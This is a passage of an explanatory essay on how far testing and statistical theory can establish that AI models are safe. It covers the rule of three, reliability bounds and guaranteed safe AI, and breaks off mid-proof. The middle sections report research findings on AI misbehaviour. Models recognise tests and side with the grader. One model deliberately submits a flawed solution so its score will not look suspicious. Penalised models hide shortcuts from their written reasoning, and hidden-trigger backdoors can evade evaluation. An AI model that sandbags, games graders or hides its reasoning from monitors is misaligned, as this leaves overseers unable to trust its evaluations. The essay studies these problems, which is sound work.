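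Greater access helped METR more than it helped the public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that reviewers had found most informative for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and describe the redacted evidence in general terms. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

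Outside scrutiny can still improve the evidence. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases like the three it disclosed in July. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was expressing personal views, doubts that outsiders can verify much yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that companies' safety claims are too high-level and imprecise to confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions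 and judge the investigators.

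## What clean test results leave open

Suppose outside investigators get all the access they want, send a model 10,000 dangerous requests, and find that it refuses every one. The model might still fail, but too rarely for 10,000 requests to show it. It might also fail when people use it under conditions the investigators didn't try. Or it might have recognized the requests as a test and behaved better than it otherwise would.

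### No failures in 10,000 trials

If a model fails each request independently with probability p, it gets through n requests without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The same expression showed how rarely a bad spam filter survives training. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

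p ≈ 3/n

If n independent tests produce no failures, 3/n is an upper limit on the true failure rate with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, the probability of at least one failure in those tests would have been more than 95%.

For 10,000 requests the limit is 0.03%, much tighter than the Hoeffding margin of 1.4 percentage points, which has to work for error rates of any size. But if people then use the model 100 million times, a failure rate of 0.03% would mean 30,000 failures. The test can't rule that out, though the true number could be zero. In the imaginary safety case for a programming model, 60 failed attempts to break into practice networks are still consistent with a success rate as high as 5%.

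The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. If the investigators wrote 100 basic requests and reworded each one 100 times, the model may handle every version of a request the same way. Counting these as 100 trials rather than 10,000 is safer, and raises the limit to 3%.

Ten million clean automated trials lower the upper limit on the failure rate to three in ten million, which still allows 300 failures a day in a service that handles a billion requests a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on the type of failure. Three hundred wrong bus times would be a nuisance, but 300 sets of working instructions for making a nerve agent could be a catastrophe.

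### A billion hours without a failure

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. A commonly quoted requirement for critical equipment on civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, did not consider this excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years from a single critical system, and each aircraft has many.

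In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of ten billion hours between failures, so a tester with one copy would wait about 1.1 million years to see the first. With 10,000 copies the wait would be 114 years, and they noted that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

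Engineers can also fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement to estimate how long it would take to meet the target. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

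Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking how confident an observer should be after seeing a program run without failing. For someone who starts with no opinion about the program, the probability that it will run for another t hours after t₀ clean hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If an observer has no prior reason to trust a program, a thousand hours of testing without a failure justify only even odds that it will run another thousand without one. Even odds of a billion more hours would take a billion failure-free hours of testing. An observer with good reasons to trust the program can start from a stronger belief. But to get even odds of a million failure-free hours from a thousand hours of testing, the observer would essentially have to believe in those odds before the test began.

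A team's good record with earlier systems adds only limited assurance. By a similar calculation, if all eight of its previous systems met their target, the probability that the ninth will do so is 9/10.

Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) concluded in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their basic message was still valid. With faster computers, engineers could simulate far more hours of operation, but they then had to worry more about whether the simulation was faithful and whether the program checking the results was right. The same concern about checking applies to language models, because researchers often use another model to judge thousands of answers. If the judge misses half of all harmful answers at random, the upper limit on their rate after a clean run doubles to 6/n. If it misses every harmful answer in a certain language, a clean run puts no limit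 on how often those occur, however many trials it includes.

### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

The rule of three uses only the fact that nothing went wrong. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each request. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a request that it almost always refuses may still produce a harmful answer once in a thousand tries, or once in a billion. They call the probability of a harmful answer the request's elicitation probability. Researchers can estimate it by sampling many answers, or they can calculate the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer, which takes much less compute and works even for probabilities too small to find by sampling.

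The forecast is based on how this probability grows among the riskiest requests. Suppose the elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ for the riskiest request in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest in 1,000. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it will shrink by another third each time the number of requests grows tenfold, to about 2.7 for the riskiest request in 10,000 and 1.8 for the riskiest in 100,000. An exponent of 1.8 means a probability of about 1.7%, so a developer who had never seen a harmful answer would have reason to expect one.

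−ln(−ln p) rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, gives reasons to expect such a line for many kinds of data. Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten riskiest requests in each test.

They tried the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of test size and forecast size, 72% of forecasts were that close. Underestimates, which give a developer false confidence, occurred in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

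The forecasts assume that future requests will come from the same distribution as the test requests, which excludes attackers who change their approach after seeing what the model refuses. They also assume that the ten riskiest test requests already show the pattern that the extreme cases will follow. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over a factor of at most 1,000, but going from 10,000 test requests to a billion real ones is a factor of 100,000. Most of their experiments also tracked one specific harmful answer or keyword, not every answer that would help an attacker.

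The method would fail on a model with a hidden trigger. If the model misbehaves only when a request contains a certain phrase, and no test request contains it, the elicitation probabilities could all be tiny and show no worrying trend.

Three papers from 2026 continue this work. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes a way to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each request with less computation, and also uses extreme value theory to predict harm on new requests. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues adapt methods that physicists and chemists use to study rare events. One way to estimate a very small probability is to break it into stages. For example, if one in ten of the answers that reach each stage pass it, one in a billion will pass all nine stages. Researchers can estimate a probability of one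 in ten with a modest sample, but they need a score that shows how close a harmless answer is to a harmful one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* covers how to grade such estimates, including when a method returns a probability of exactly zero.

### Agents outside their test conditions

Even a perfect forecast of rare failures would cover only the conditions of the test. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that many safety failures come from distribution shift. A developer has presumably fixed the bad behavior that appeared in training, so new bad behavior in use often reflects a difference between the conditions of training and use. Plaut accepts some exceptions, such as failures too rare for anyone to have noticed.

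One of Plaut's examples is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent jumps over gaps and avoids enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When researchers moved the coin, the agent jumped past it and ran to the right wall. It still played skillfully but pursued the wrong goal. Running to the wall and fetching the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, so more levels of the same kind could not have shown which goal the agent had learned.

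Agents that work on long tasks can also create unfamiliar conditions for themselves. Suppose a company asks an agent to modernize its billing software over two days. In the first hour, the agent installs the wrong version of a component. Everything it sees afterwards, including error messages, failed tests and its own attempted repairs, depends on that mistake. By the second day, it may be working in a situation no tester thought of, perhaps with passwords it came across while working. Because its earlier steps helped produce its later ones, the later steps are not independent draws from a fixed distribution.

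Testers can avoid the problem of dependence between steps by counting each complete task as one trial. But 300 two-day tasks without a failure only put an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate per task, and that bound applies only to similar tasks.

Models can be inconsistent even when the conditions hardly change. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions that people find easy, tested 18 models on 544 questions in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Given several tries, the same models could solve every group, so they had the ability but did not use it reliably. Some of this drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, gets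 four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five recent models had gotten wrong, so the 86% doesn't measure reliability in everyday use. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The exam was also limited to single questions and answers, so it doesn't measure what happens over a long task. An agent that has to get hundreds of steps right has many more chances to go wrong, though it can sometimes notice a mistake and correct it. But the results do show that answering a test question correctly once is weak evidence that a model will handle the next version of it.

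Plaut thinks developers can't train for every situation, so agents should recognize unfamiliar ones and ask for help. This worked only moderately well in CoinRun. Some sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at random. One of the two best methods asked when the agent had no clear favorite among its possible actions. The other had a fixed chance of asking at every step, so it was most likely to ask on levels that took a long time. This second method succeeded partly because running to the wrong place does no damage in the game, whereas an agent deleting the wrong files might finish before it asked.

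Plaut also counts the change from supervised to unsupervised work as a distribution shift. An agent might behave well only while people are watching. This shift is particularly hard to test for, because a test is itself a form of supervision.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

METR's main concern about the alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.6 was evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Researchers can look for it in the reasoning that models write before they answer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used this method to look for a closely related behavior, reasoning about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work. In tests designed to bring this out, two versions of OpenAI's o3 wrote about their grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts. They took actions aimed at the grader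 in 39% to 42%, so they must sometimes have done so without mentioning it, and counting what models write misses those cases.

A model can also deliberately do worse on a test. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, in which a model obtained the correct answers without permission and then submitted a deliberately flawed solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." On a test of dangerous abilities, this behavior could make a capable model look safe. The assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

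Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI wanted to know whether a model was doing what its developers intended or whatever its grader rewarded. Normally these are the same, so a model behaves the same way with either aim. To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of each model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then got a programming task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

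Researchers tested versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed to improve ability and included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% after reading that it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so its honesty depended mostly on what it had read about the grader. In 14 programming tests, the tendency to side with the grader also generally grew during training, though the amount varied by test.

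These were not the versions of o3 that OpenAI released. As a side effect, both sets of invented documents made the early version break fewer promises than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. The comparison between the two copies still shows that the grader's supposed preferences changed the behavior. Most alignment tests have a grader too, so a model like the late version could pass them without sharing its developers' aims.

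Google's report gives a different example, from a small training run outside any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. According to passages quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

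Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the number grew in line with those signs, to 126 at the end. Its reasoning would have mentioned 89 shortcuts at the start and about 80 at the end, so the number left out would have grown from 11 to about 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen an improvement while the behavior was getting worse. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model's reasoning mentioned shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

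### Why more test cases don't help

The rule of three can include evaluation awareness. Suppose a model recognizes a fraction a of the tests and always behaves well in those. In all other situations, including real use, it fails at a rate q. Its failure rate on the tests is then (1 − a)q, so n clean results imply

q ≤ 3 / (n(1 − a))

If the model recognizes none of the tests, 10,000 clean results limit q to 0.03%, as before. If it recognizes 99% of them, the limit rises to 3%, which allows up to three million failures in 100 million uses. If it recognizes every test, the denominator is zero, so no number of clean results puts a limit on q.

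The investigators don't know a and can't infer it from clean results, because a safe model and a model that recognizes every test produce the same results. Writing new questions can help with contamination, where a model has seen particular questions in training, but it doesn't solve this problem, because a model can still recognize an unfamiliar question as the kind testers ask.

### Realistic tests, internal measurements and deployment records

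One remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work, for example by building them from records of how people use a model. In the formula above, reducing the share of recognized tests from 99% to 90% lowers the limit from 3% to 0.3%. But realistic tests can be dangerous if they reach real systems. When testers wrongly tell a model that it is in a simulation, as in the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, the model may be less careful because it has reason to think its actions will have no consequences. Testers also can't safely give a model a real opportunity to cause the worst harms, such as taking control of its developer's computers.

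Højmark and colleagues get around the problem another way, by training the grader's preference into the model instead of stating it in the prompt. A model that reads the preference in its prompt might recognize a test, and they saw this happen when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and sided with the user. Training makes the setup less conspicuous, and they suggest that researchers could study other tendencies in the same way. But the method requires permission to retrain the model, and the altered copies may differ from the model people will use.

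Researchers also look for signs of evaluation awareness in a model's activations, the numbers that a network computes on the way to its answer. Højmark and colleagues describe activations as a source of evidence about reasoning that a model never writes down. With a reliable detector, investigators could discard the tests that the model recognized. If 100 of the 10,000 remained, the results would support a limit of only 3%. It is hard to show that a detector is reliable, though, because nobody can look up whether the model really recognized a test. If developers trained a model to avoid setting off the detector, they might also lose the signal while the behavior continued, as happened at Google.

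Records of real use avoid some of these problems because nobody has to imitate the conditions. Jones and colleagues propose updating their forecasts while a model is in use, so that a developer can see a dangerous behavior becoming more likely before it happens. A company could also release a model in stages. After n clean uses, the rule of three limits the failure rate to 3/n, so another n uses should produce no more than about three failures on average. The company could double the number of uses at each stage and stop if something went wrong.

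Staged release depends on conditions staying the same and on people noticing failures when they happen, and it is doubtful that they would notice slow sabotage. It also means accepting a few failures, which is reasonable when the failure is a rude answer but not when it could kill thousands of people. For systems whose safety requirements exceed what anyone can demonstrate in advance, Littlewood and Strigini saw two honest choices. Society could decide not to use such systems, or openly set a less demanding requirement, at least at first, and treat that as a political decision about acceptable risk.

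## What statistical bounds say about large models today

No practical number of failure-free tests can show that a failure happens less than once in a billion uses, which raises the question of whether a theorem could. Classical bounds were uninformative for large networks because they had to cover every function a network could represent. Newer bounds also take into account the particular model that training produced. Since 2017, researchers have used them to get informative numbers, first for small image classifiers and then for language models with billions of weights.

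### Favoring some models in advance

The bound for the office's million spam filters allowed each filter the same tiny probability of failure, δ divided by a million. The office could also divide δ unequally. Before seeing any mail, it gives each filter h a share P(h), with all the shares adding up to 1, and allows that filter a failure probability of P(h)δ. The union bound still limits the total to δ. With n messages, the true error of every filter then exceeds its measured error by at most

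√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

For 10,000 messages and δ = 0.01, equal shares of one in a million give a margin of 3.0 percentage points. A filter with a share of one in ten has a margin of 1.9 points, and one with a share of one in a billion has a margin of 3.6. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes that the bound reduces to the textbook PAC bound when all shares are equal.

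Theorists call P the prior. The bound here holds even if the prior is wrong, unlike the average-case results of Haussler, Kearns and Schapire, which assume that the true rule is drawn from the prior. An office that favors the wrong filters gets a looser bound, but the bound is still valid as long as the office fixed the shares before looking at the data.

A network's weights can take any value in a continuous range, so no exact setting has a positive share. PAC-Bayes, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, avoids this problem by bounding the average error of a whole distribution of networks, Q. The user draws a fresh set of weights from Q for each prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

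true error ≤ training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n))

where both errors are averages over Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over networks drawn from Q. It is zero if Q equals P, and it grows as training concentrates Q on networks that were improbable under P. Suppose the prior for one weight is a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and training moves the center to 1. If the new curve has a standard deviation of 0.1, the divergence is 2.3. If it has a standard deviation of 0.5, the divergence is only 0.8. A network that works with roughly set weights therefore gets a better bound than one that needs precise weights.

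### The first useful numbers

In the early 2000s, Langford and Caruana used PAC-Bayes to get informative bounds for networks with two hidden units. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, extended the idea to networks with hundreds of thousands of weights or more. They reduced MNIST to two classes, digits 0 to 4 and digits 5 to 9, and trained on 55,000 images. They centered the prior on the random weights each network had before training. After training each network in the ordinary way, they put a bell curve around each weight and adjusted the curves to minimize the bound, widening them where this caused few mistakes.

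For a network with 471,000 weights, the divergence was 5,144, or about 0.01 per weight. The formula above then limits the true error to about 24%, and a tighter version of the theorem gave 16.1%. Unlike VC dimension, the divergence depends on what the network learned. When Dziugaite and Roy trained the same design on random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 and the bound was vacuous.

The 16.1% guarantee applies to the randomized network, which draws new weights for every prediction, not to the network that ordinary training produced. The randomized network misclassified about 3.4% of 10,000 test images, so held-out data still gave a much tighter limit on its error than the theorem did.

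### Counting bits

A simpler prior is based on file size. Someone chooses a file format before seeing the data and gives a model that takes up C bits a share of about 2^(−C). The margin for one ordinary, non-randomized model is then roughly

√(C ln 2 / (2n))

There are at most 2^C files of C bits, so this is another case of the finite-class bound. A short file that fits a lot of data is unlikely to do so by luck.

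For a model that fits into 8 million bits (one megabyte), with a billion independent training examples and a loss between 0 and 1, C ln 2 is about 5.5 million. Dividing by two billion gives 0.0028, and its square root is about 0.053, so the gap is at most about 5 percentage points. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bits each, takes up 140 billion bits. With the same data, the limit on the gap would be about 700 percentage points.

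The guarantee applies to the model as stored in the file. If an engineer rounds the weights to save space, any extra mistakes the rounded model makes count towards its training error, and the guarantee does not cover the original model.

### Why text needs different mathematics

Text breaks the assumption that examples are independent. After "The capital of France is", the next token (a word or word fragment) is nearly certain, so a billion tokens of running text can't be counted as a billion independent examples.

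Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, treated each document as one example. Documents picked at random can be independent even though the words inside them aren't, but a dataset has far fewer documents than tokens. The usual loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, was also a problem because it has no upper limit. They capped it by mixing a little random guessing into the model's predictions.

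To get an informative bound, researchers had to train a version of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights, that compresses into a very small file. The theorem guarantees that this compressed model picks the wrong next token at most 96.4% of the time, compared with 99.99% for guessing. Its loss is at most 12.1 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for guessing. Each one-bit reduction in loss doubles the probability given to the right token, so 12.1 bits corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 4,400. The uncompressed model had a measured loss of 4.35 bits, or about 1 in 20, but its bound was 70.8 bits, which is vacuous because it is worse than guessing. The compressed model, which has the informative guarantee, often wrote ungrammatical text and would be of little practical use.

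A year later, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, treated tokens instead of documents as the data points. At each point in the text, they compare the loss on the actual next token with the expected loss over all the tokens that could have come next. Given the preceding text, this difference averages to zero. A running total of such differences is a martingale, and Azuma's inequality limits how far it is likely to stray from zero, much as Hoeffding's inequality does for independent examples.

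Rounding the weights of Meta's LLaMA2 models to about two bits each, without retraining, gave informative bounds based on 1.2 trillion tokens. The rounded 7-billion-weight model picks the wrong next token at most 47.5% of the time, and the rounded 70-billion-weight model at most 58.3%. The larger model's bound is worse because its file is larger, which adds about 20 percentage points under the compression formula, compared with 6 for the smaller model.

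These models write good text, but the theorem covers only new next tokens after passages already in the dataset, not new passages. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many different tokens can follow most passages, so memorization alone can't produce a good bound. They also estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models and found a correlation of about 98% with accuracy on other tasks. That figure comes from only four models, which differ mainly in size, and almost any measure of quality improves with size.

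Bounds can get tighter as models grow. Developers who want the best model for a given computing budget train on about 20 tokens per weight, so the model's file size per training token stays about the same at larger sizes. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) derives an inequality that also accounts for how much the loss varies from token to token. Better models have less of this variation, and the bounds got tighter with size for the Pythia family of open models, with weights rounded to four bits each. In a typical example, the bound adds about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits) to a training loss of about 2, while random guessing gives a loss of about 11. That guarantees the right token a probability of about 1 in 45, compared with 1 in 7 on the training text.

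### Accuracy on tasks and unmodified networks

Few users care about next-token loss. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) instead bounded accuracy on mathematics problems, programming tasks, general-knowledge questions and database queries. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion weights, and trained a large add-on to it by rewarding answers that a program could verify as correct. They then trained a much smaller add-on to imitate the results and rounded each of its weights to one of five values. Because they fixed the base model in advance, only the small add-on counts towards the file size.

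A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same problem correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Zhu and colleagues treated the random numbers behind each answer as part of the example, along with the problem. Together these determine the answer, so the compression argument applies. With 95% confidence, they could guarantee an accuracy 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. The small add-on kept 84% to 97% of the large one's accuracy, so this guarantee covers a model that people might use.

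The proof assumes that the base model does not depend on the training problems. This is hard to check, and many of the problems came from public datasets. If Qwen's original training data included some of them, the proof would not apply. A held-out test would also be more precise. With 4,096 fresh problems, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 2 percentage points, whatever the size of the add-on.

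Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, found a way to cover an ordinary network without changing it. They train a simpler stand-in that has a good bound, and count how often the two networks disagree on extra images. Whenever the original is wrong, either the stand-in is wrong too or the two disagree, so

error of the original ≤ error of the stand-in + rate of disagreement

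Counting disagreements between a network and its stand-in doesn't require labels. For a network with a 5.8% test error on CIFAR-10, the upper bound on error was 28% with a PAC-Bayes stand-in and 35% with a compressed one. An older kind of bound, based on the size of the weights, gave 3.8 × 10²¹%. The lowest bound, 17%, came from training the stand-in on a random part of the data and testing it on the rest, which is ordinary held-out testing.

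The method may be most useful for comparing two versions of one model. Bazinet and colleagues rounded the weights of two text classifiers to four bits, which saves memory, and showed that this could change their error rates by at most about 2 percentage points. A developer who tests one version of a model but releases another that is cheaper to run could limit the difference in error rates the same way.

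Other researchers are looking for better priors and measures of complexity. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the features a model uses, which number in the tens of thousands, instead of its weights. For GPT-2 small, the bound was 14.84 bits per token, barely better than guessing, while the measured loss was 7.37. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) applies PAC-Bayes to choosing a prompt instead of training weights. If the prior gives equal probability to each token in a vocabulary of 50,000, every token in the prompt adds ln 50,000, or 10.8, to the complexity term. For a 20-token prompt chosen with 500 examples, the margin is about 47 points. If a prior that favors ordinary English reduced the added complexity to 3 per token, the margin would fall to about 25 points.

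### Wilson's case that deep learning is not so mysterious

Andrew Gordon Wilson, who worked on all three of the language-model papers by Lotfi, Finzi and their colleagues, argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that older theory already accommodates the results that seemed to require a new one. The central idea is a soft inductive bias, which means allowing every model but preferring the simple ones, as a prior does. An engineer can also prevent overfitting by banning complicated models, as an office would by allowing only filters with at most 20 words.

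On this view, it doesn't matter that a network can fit random labels, because it can still tend toward simpler solutions when the labels have a pattern. Dziugaite and Roy's two divergences, 5,144 and 201,131, fit this account well. So does double descent, in which larger models fit the training data exactly with smaller norms. Wilson notes that Gaussian processes, an older and well-understood statistical method, behave like neural networks in this respect. Both assign a lower probability to the data as researchers alter more of the labels, and this probability is closely related to PAC-Bayes bounds.

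One objection is that the bounds show that a network will generalize if it fits its data and compresses well, but don't explain why gradient descent finds such networks. Dziugaite and Roy left that question open, and Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their own argument doesn't explain why the models' complexity is low. PAC-Bayes bounds also still fail in Nagarajan and Kolter's examples, even though the model is almost perfect on new data.

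Explaining a result after the fact is also easier than predicting it. Researchers computed these bounds after deep networks had succeeded, and tried various ways of compressing the models until the bounds became informative. This doesn't invalidate the bounds, but PAC-Bayes was more than ten years old when AlexNet won, and it does not seem to have led anyone to expect that result. Wilson is right that deep learning doesn't contradict the older theory, but also concedes that deep learning is different and mysterious in other ways.

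### Learning mechanics

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) want to study the training process itself. They call their program "learning mechanics", by analogy with branches of physics such as statistical mechanics. They care more about accurately predicting average behavior than about proving worst-case bounds, and they expect experiments to test their predictions. As evidence that such a theory is emerging, they cite simple networks that can be solved exactly, limiting cases such as infinitely wide networks, and empirical laws that hold across many systems. They also cite progress in separating the effects of different training settings, and similar behavior in networks that were trained differently.

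The smallest solvable case multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. Suppose the correct product is 1, both weights start at the same small value, and gradient descent reduces the squared error in very small steps. With a suitable unit of training time t, the product s = ab follows

ds/dt = 2s(1 − s)

If s starts at 0.0001, it is only 0.01 at t = 2.3, but it reaches 0.5 at t = 4.6 and 0.99 at t = 6.9. Unlike a generalization bound, the equation predicts that a long plateau will be followed by sudden improvement, and it predicts when that improvement will come.

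Scaling laws are the best-known empirical laws. For a model with N weights and D training tokens, the loss is approximately

E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the loss that no model could avoid, and researchers estimate the other constants from smaller training runs. With β = 0.37, a value that Finzi and colleagues use, ten times as much data reduces the last term by 57%. Developers use such laws to decide how large a model to train, although no theorem guarantees that the pattern will continue.

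Simon and colleagues admit that theory is still little used in everyday practice. They give the practical example of a method for choosing training settings on a small model and transferring them to a large one. In their program, they give up guarantees in exchange for better forecasts, much as Buntine proposed in 1989. The program also deals mainly with broad statistics, so it wouldn't show what a particular network has learned to do.

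### What this offers safety

A theorem showing that a model's next-token loss on new web text was almost exactly its training loss would be little evidence about whether the model acts harmfully. Predicting the next line of a bomb-making manual lowers a model's loss, so a low loss may even reflect dangerous knowledge. The theorem would also apply to text that people have already written, not to what the model writes when asked for help. Finzi and colleagues recognize that the quality of generated text may matter more than this loss. Developers train chat models partly to refuse harmful requests, yet Lotfi and colleagues found that the chat versions of LLaMA2 had looser bounds than the originals.

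Researchers could instead assign a loss of 1 to harmful answers and 0 to all others, and adapt the method of Zhu and colleagues. A margin of 6 points would be too wide to show that a harm stays below one in a million. If no training example produced a harmful answer, the finite-class bound for perfect filters would give a much tighter limit, but that limit would still depend on the size of the add-on. The margins that Zhu and colleagues report imply an add-on of around 6,000 bits. At 95% confidence, a limit of one in a million would then require about 4 billion training examples with no harmful answers. By the rule of three, 3 million held-out tests with no harmful answers would be enough.

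Both calculations assume that future requests resemble the ones already seen, so neither applies when attackers adapt or when a model can tell it is being evaluated. Zhu and colleagues also exclude online tools that change over time, although agents often use them.

Learning mechanics might help safety indirectly. Simon and colleagues hope it will give regulators clearer terms for describing models and support mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network. But a theory could predict a model's average loss very accurately without revealing a hidden phrase that makes the model misbehave.

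### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, can already give engineers a useful guarantee for some narrow tasks. Suppose a bank's check reader assigns a probability to each of the ten digits. An engineer takes 999 labeled images not used in training, records the probability that the check reader gave to the correct digit in each, ranks these values from highest to lowest, and notes the 900th, say 0.08. For every new image, the check reader then lists all the digits with a probability of at least 0.08. A clear 7 produces a list with only 7. A messy 4 might produce a list with 4 and 9, and the bank can send that check to a person.

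The list contains the correct digit with probability at least 90%. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 999, its value is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and the list misses the correct digit only if the value is among the lowest 100. This argument doesn't involve the weights, so it works for a network of any size, although a network that reads digits poorly will produce long lists.

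The 90% is an average over all images, so the reader could fail much more often on one customer's handwriting. It also doesn't apply to the one-digit lists alone, which the bank would accept automatically. If 800 of 1,000 lists have one digit, all 100 expected mistakes could be among them, which would make their error rate 12.5%. The method is also harder to apply to a chatbot, which has no short list of possible answers.

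A statistical bound can still help set up a filter for dangerous requests. Suppose an engineer uses the filter to give 999 known dangerous requests a suspicion score, then blocks any new request that scores at least as high as the tenth-lowest of those scores. The next dangerous request from the same source has at most a 1% chance of getting through. This limit does not apply to an attacker who keeps rewording a request until it gets through.

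## Safety by mathematical proof and its critics

A patient attacker can beat the filter's 1% limit, but a proof that covered every possible request would leave no successful attack to find. Engineers who want that kind of certainty use formal verification. They write a specification, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, and a computer checks a proof that the system always meets it.

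Engineers have used mathematical proofs for decades to verify small, critical programs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes something similar for powerful AI. Its 17 authors, who include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, think tests alone can't justify enough confidence in systems as critical as aircraft or nuclear plants. They note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

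### A power-grid controller in three parts

Guaranteed safe AI, as Dalrymple and colleagues call it, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier guarantees, ideally with a proof that anyone can check, that the system meets the specification as long as the world model is right.

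Supporters often use the power grid as an example. Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, suggests requirements such as never letting the voltage fall below a set level and always keeping a certain number of minutes of backup power. Suppose a town has a transmission line, a large battery and a backup generator, and an AI system decides when to use the battery instead of buying power. The specification requires the battery to always hold at least 10 megawatt-hours (MWh), enough to supply the town for ten minutes at 60 megawatts.

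The world model consists of three assumptions. The battery serves only the town, which never draws more than 60 megawatts, so the charge falls by at most 1 MWh a minute. The generator can supply the whole town within five minutes of starting. The charge meter is accurate.

Engineers add a simple program that checks the charge once a minute. If the charge is below 16 MWh, the program takes control from the AI, starts the generator and runs it until the battery has recharged. The proof takes three steps:

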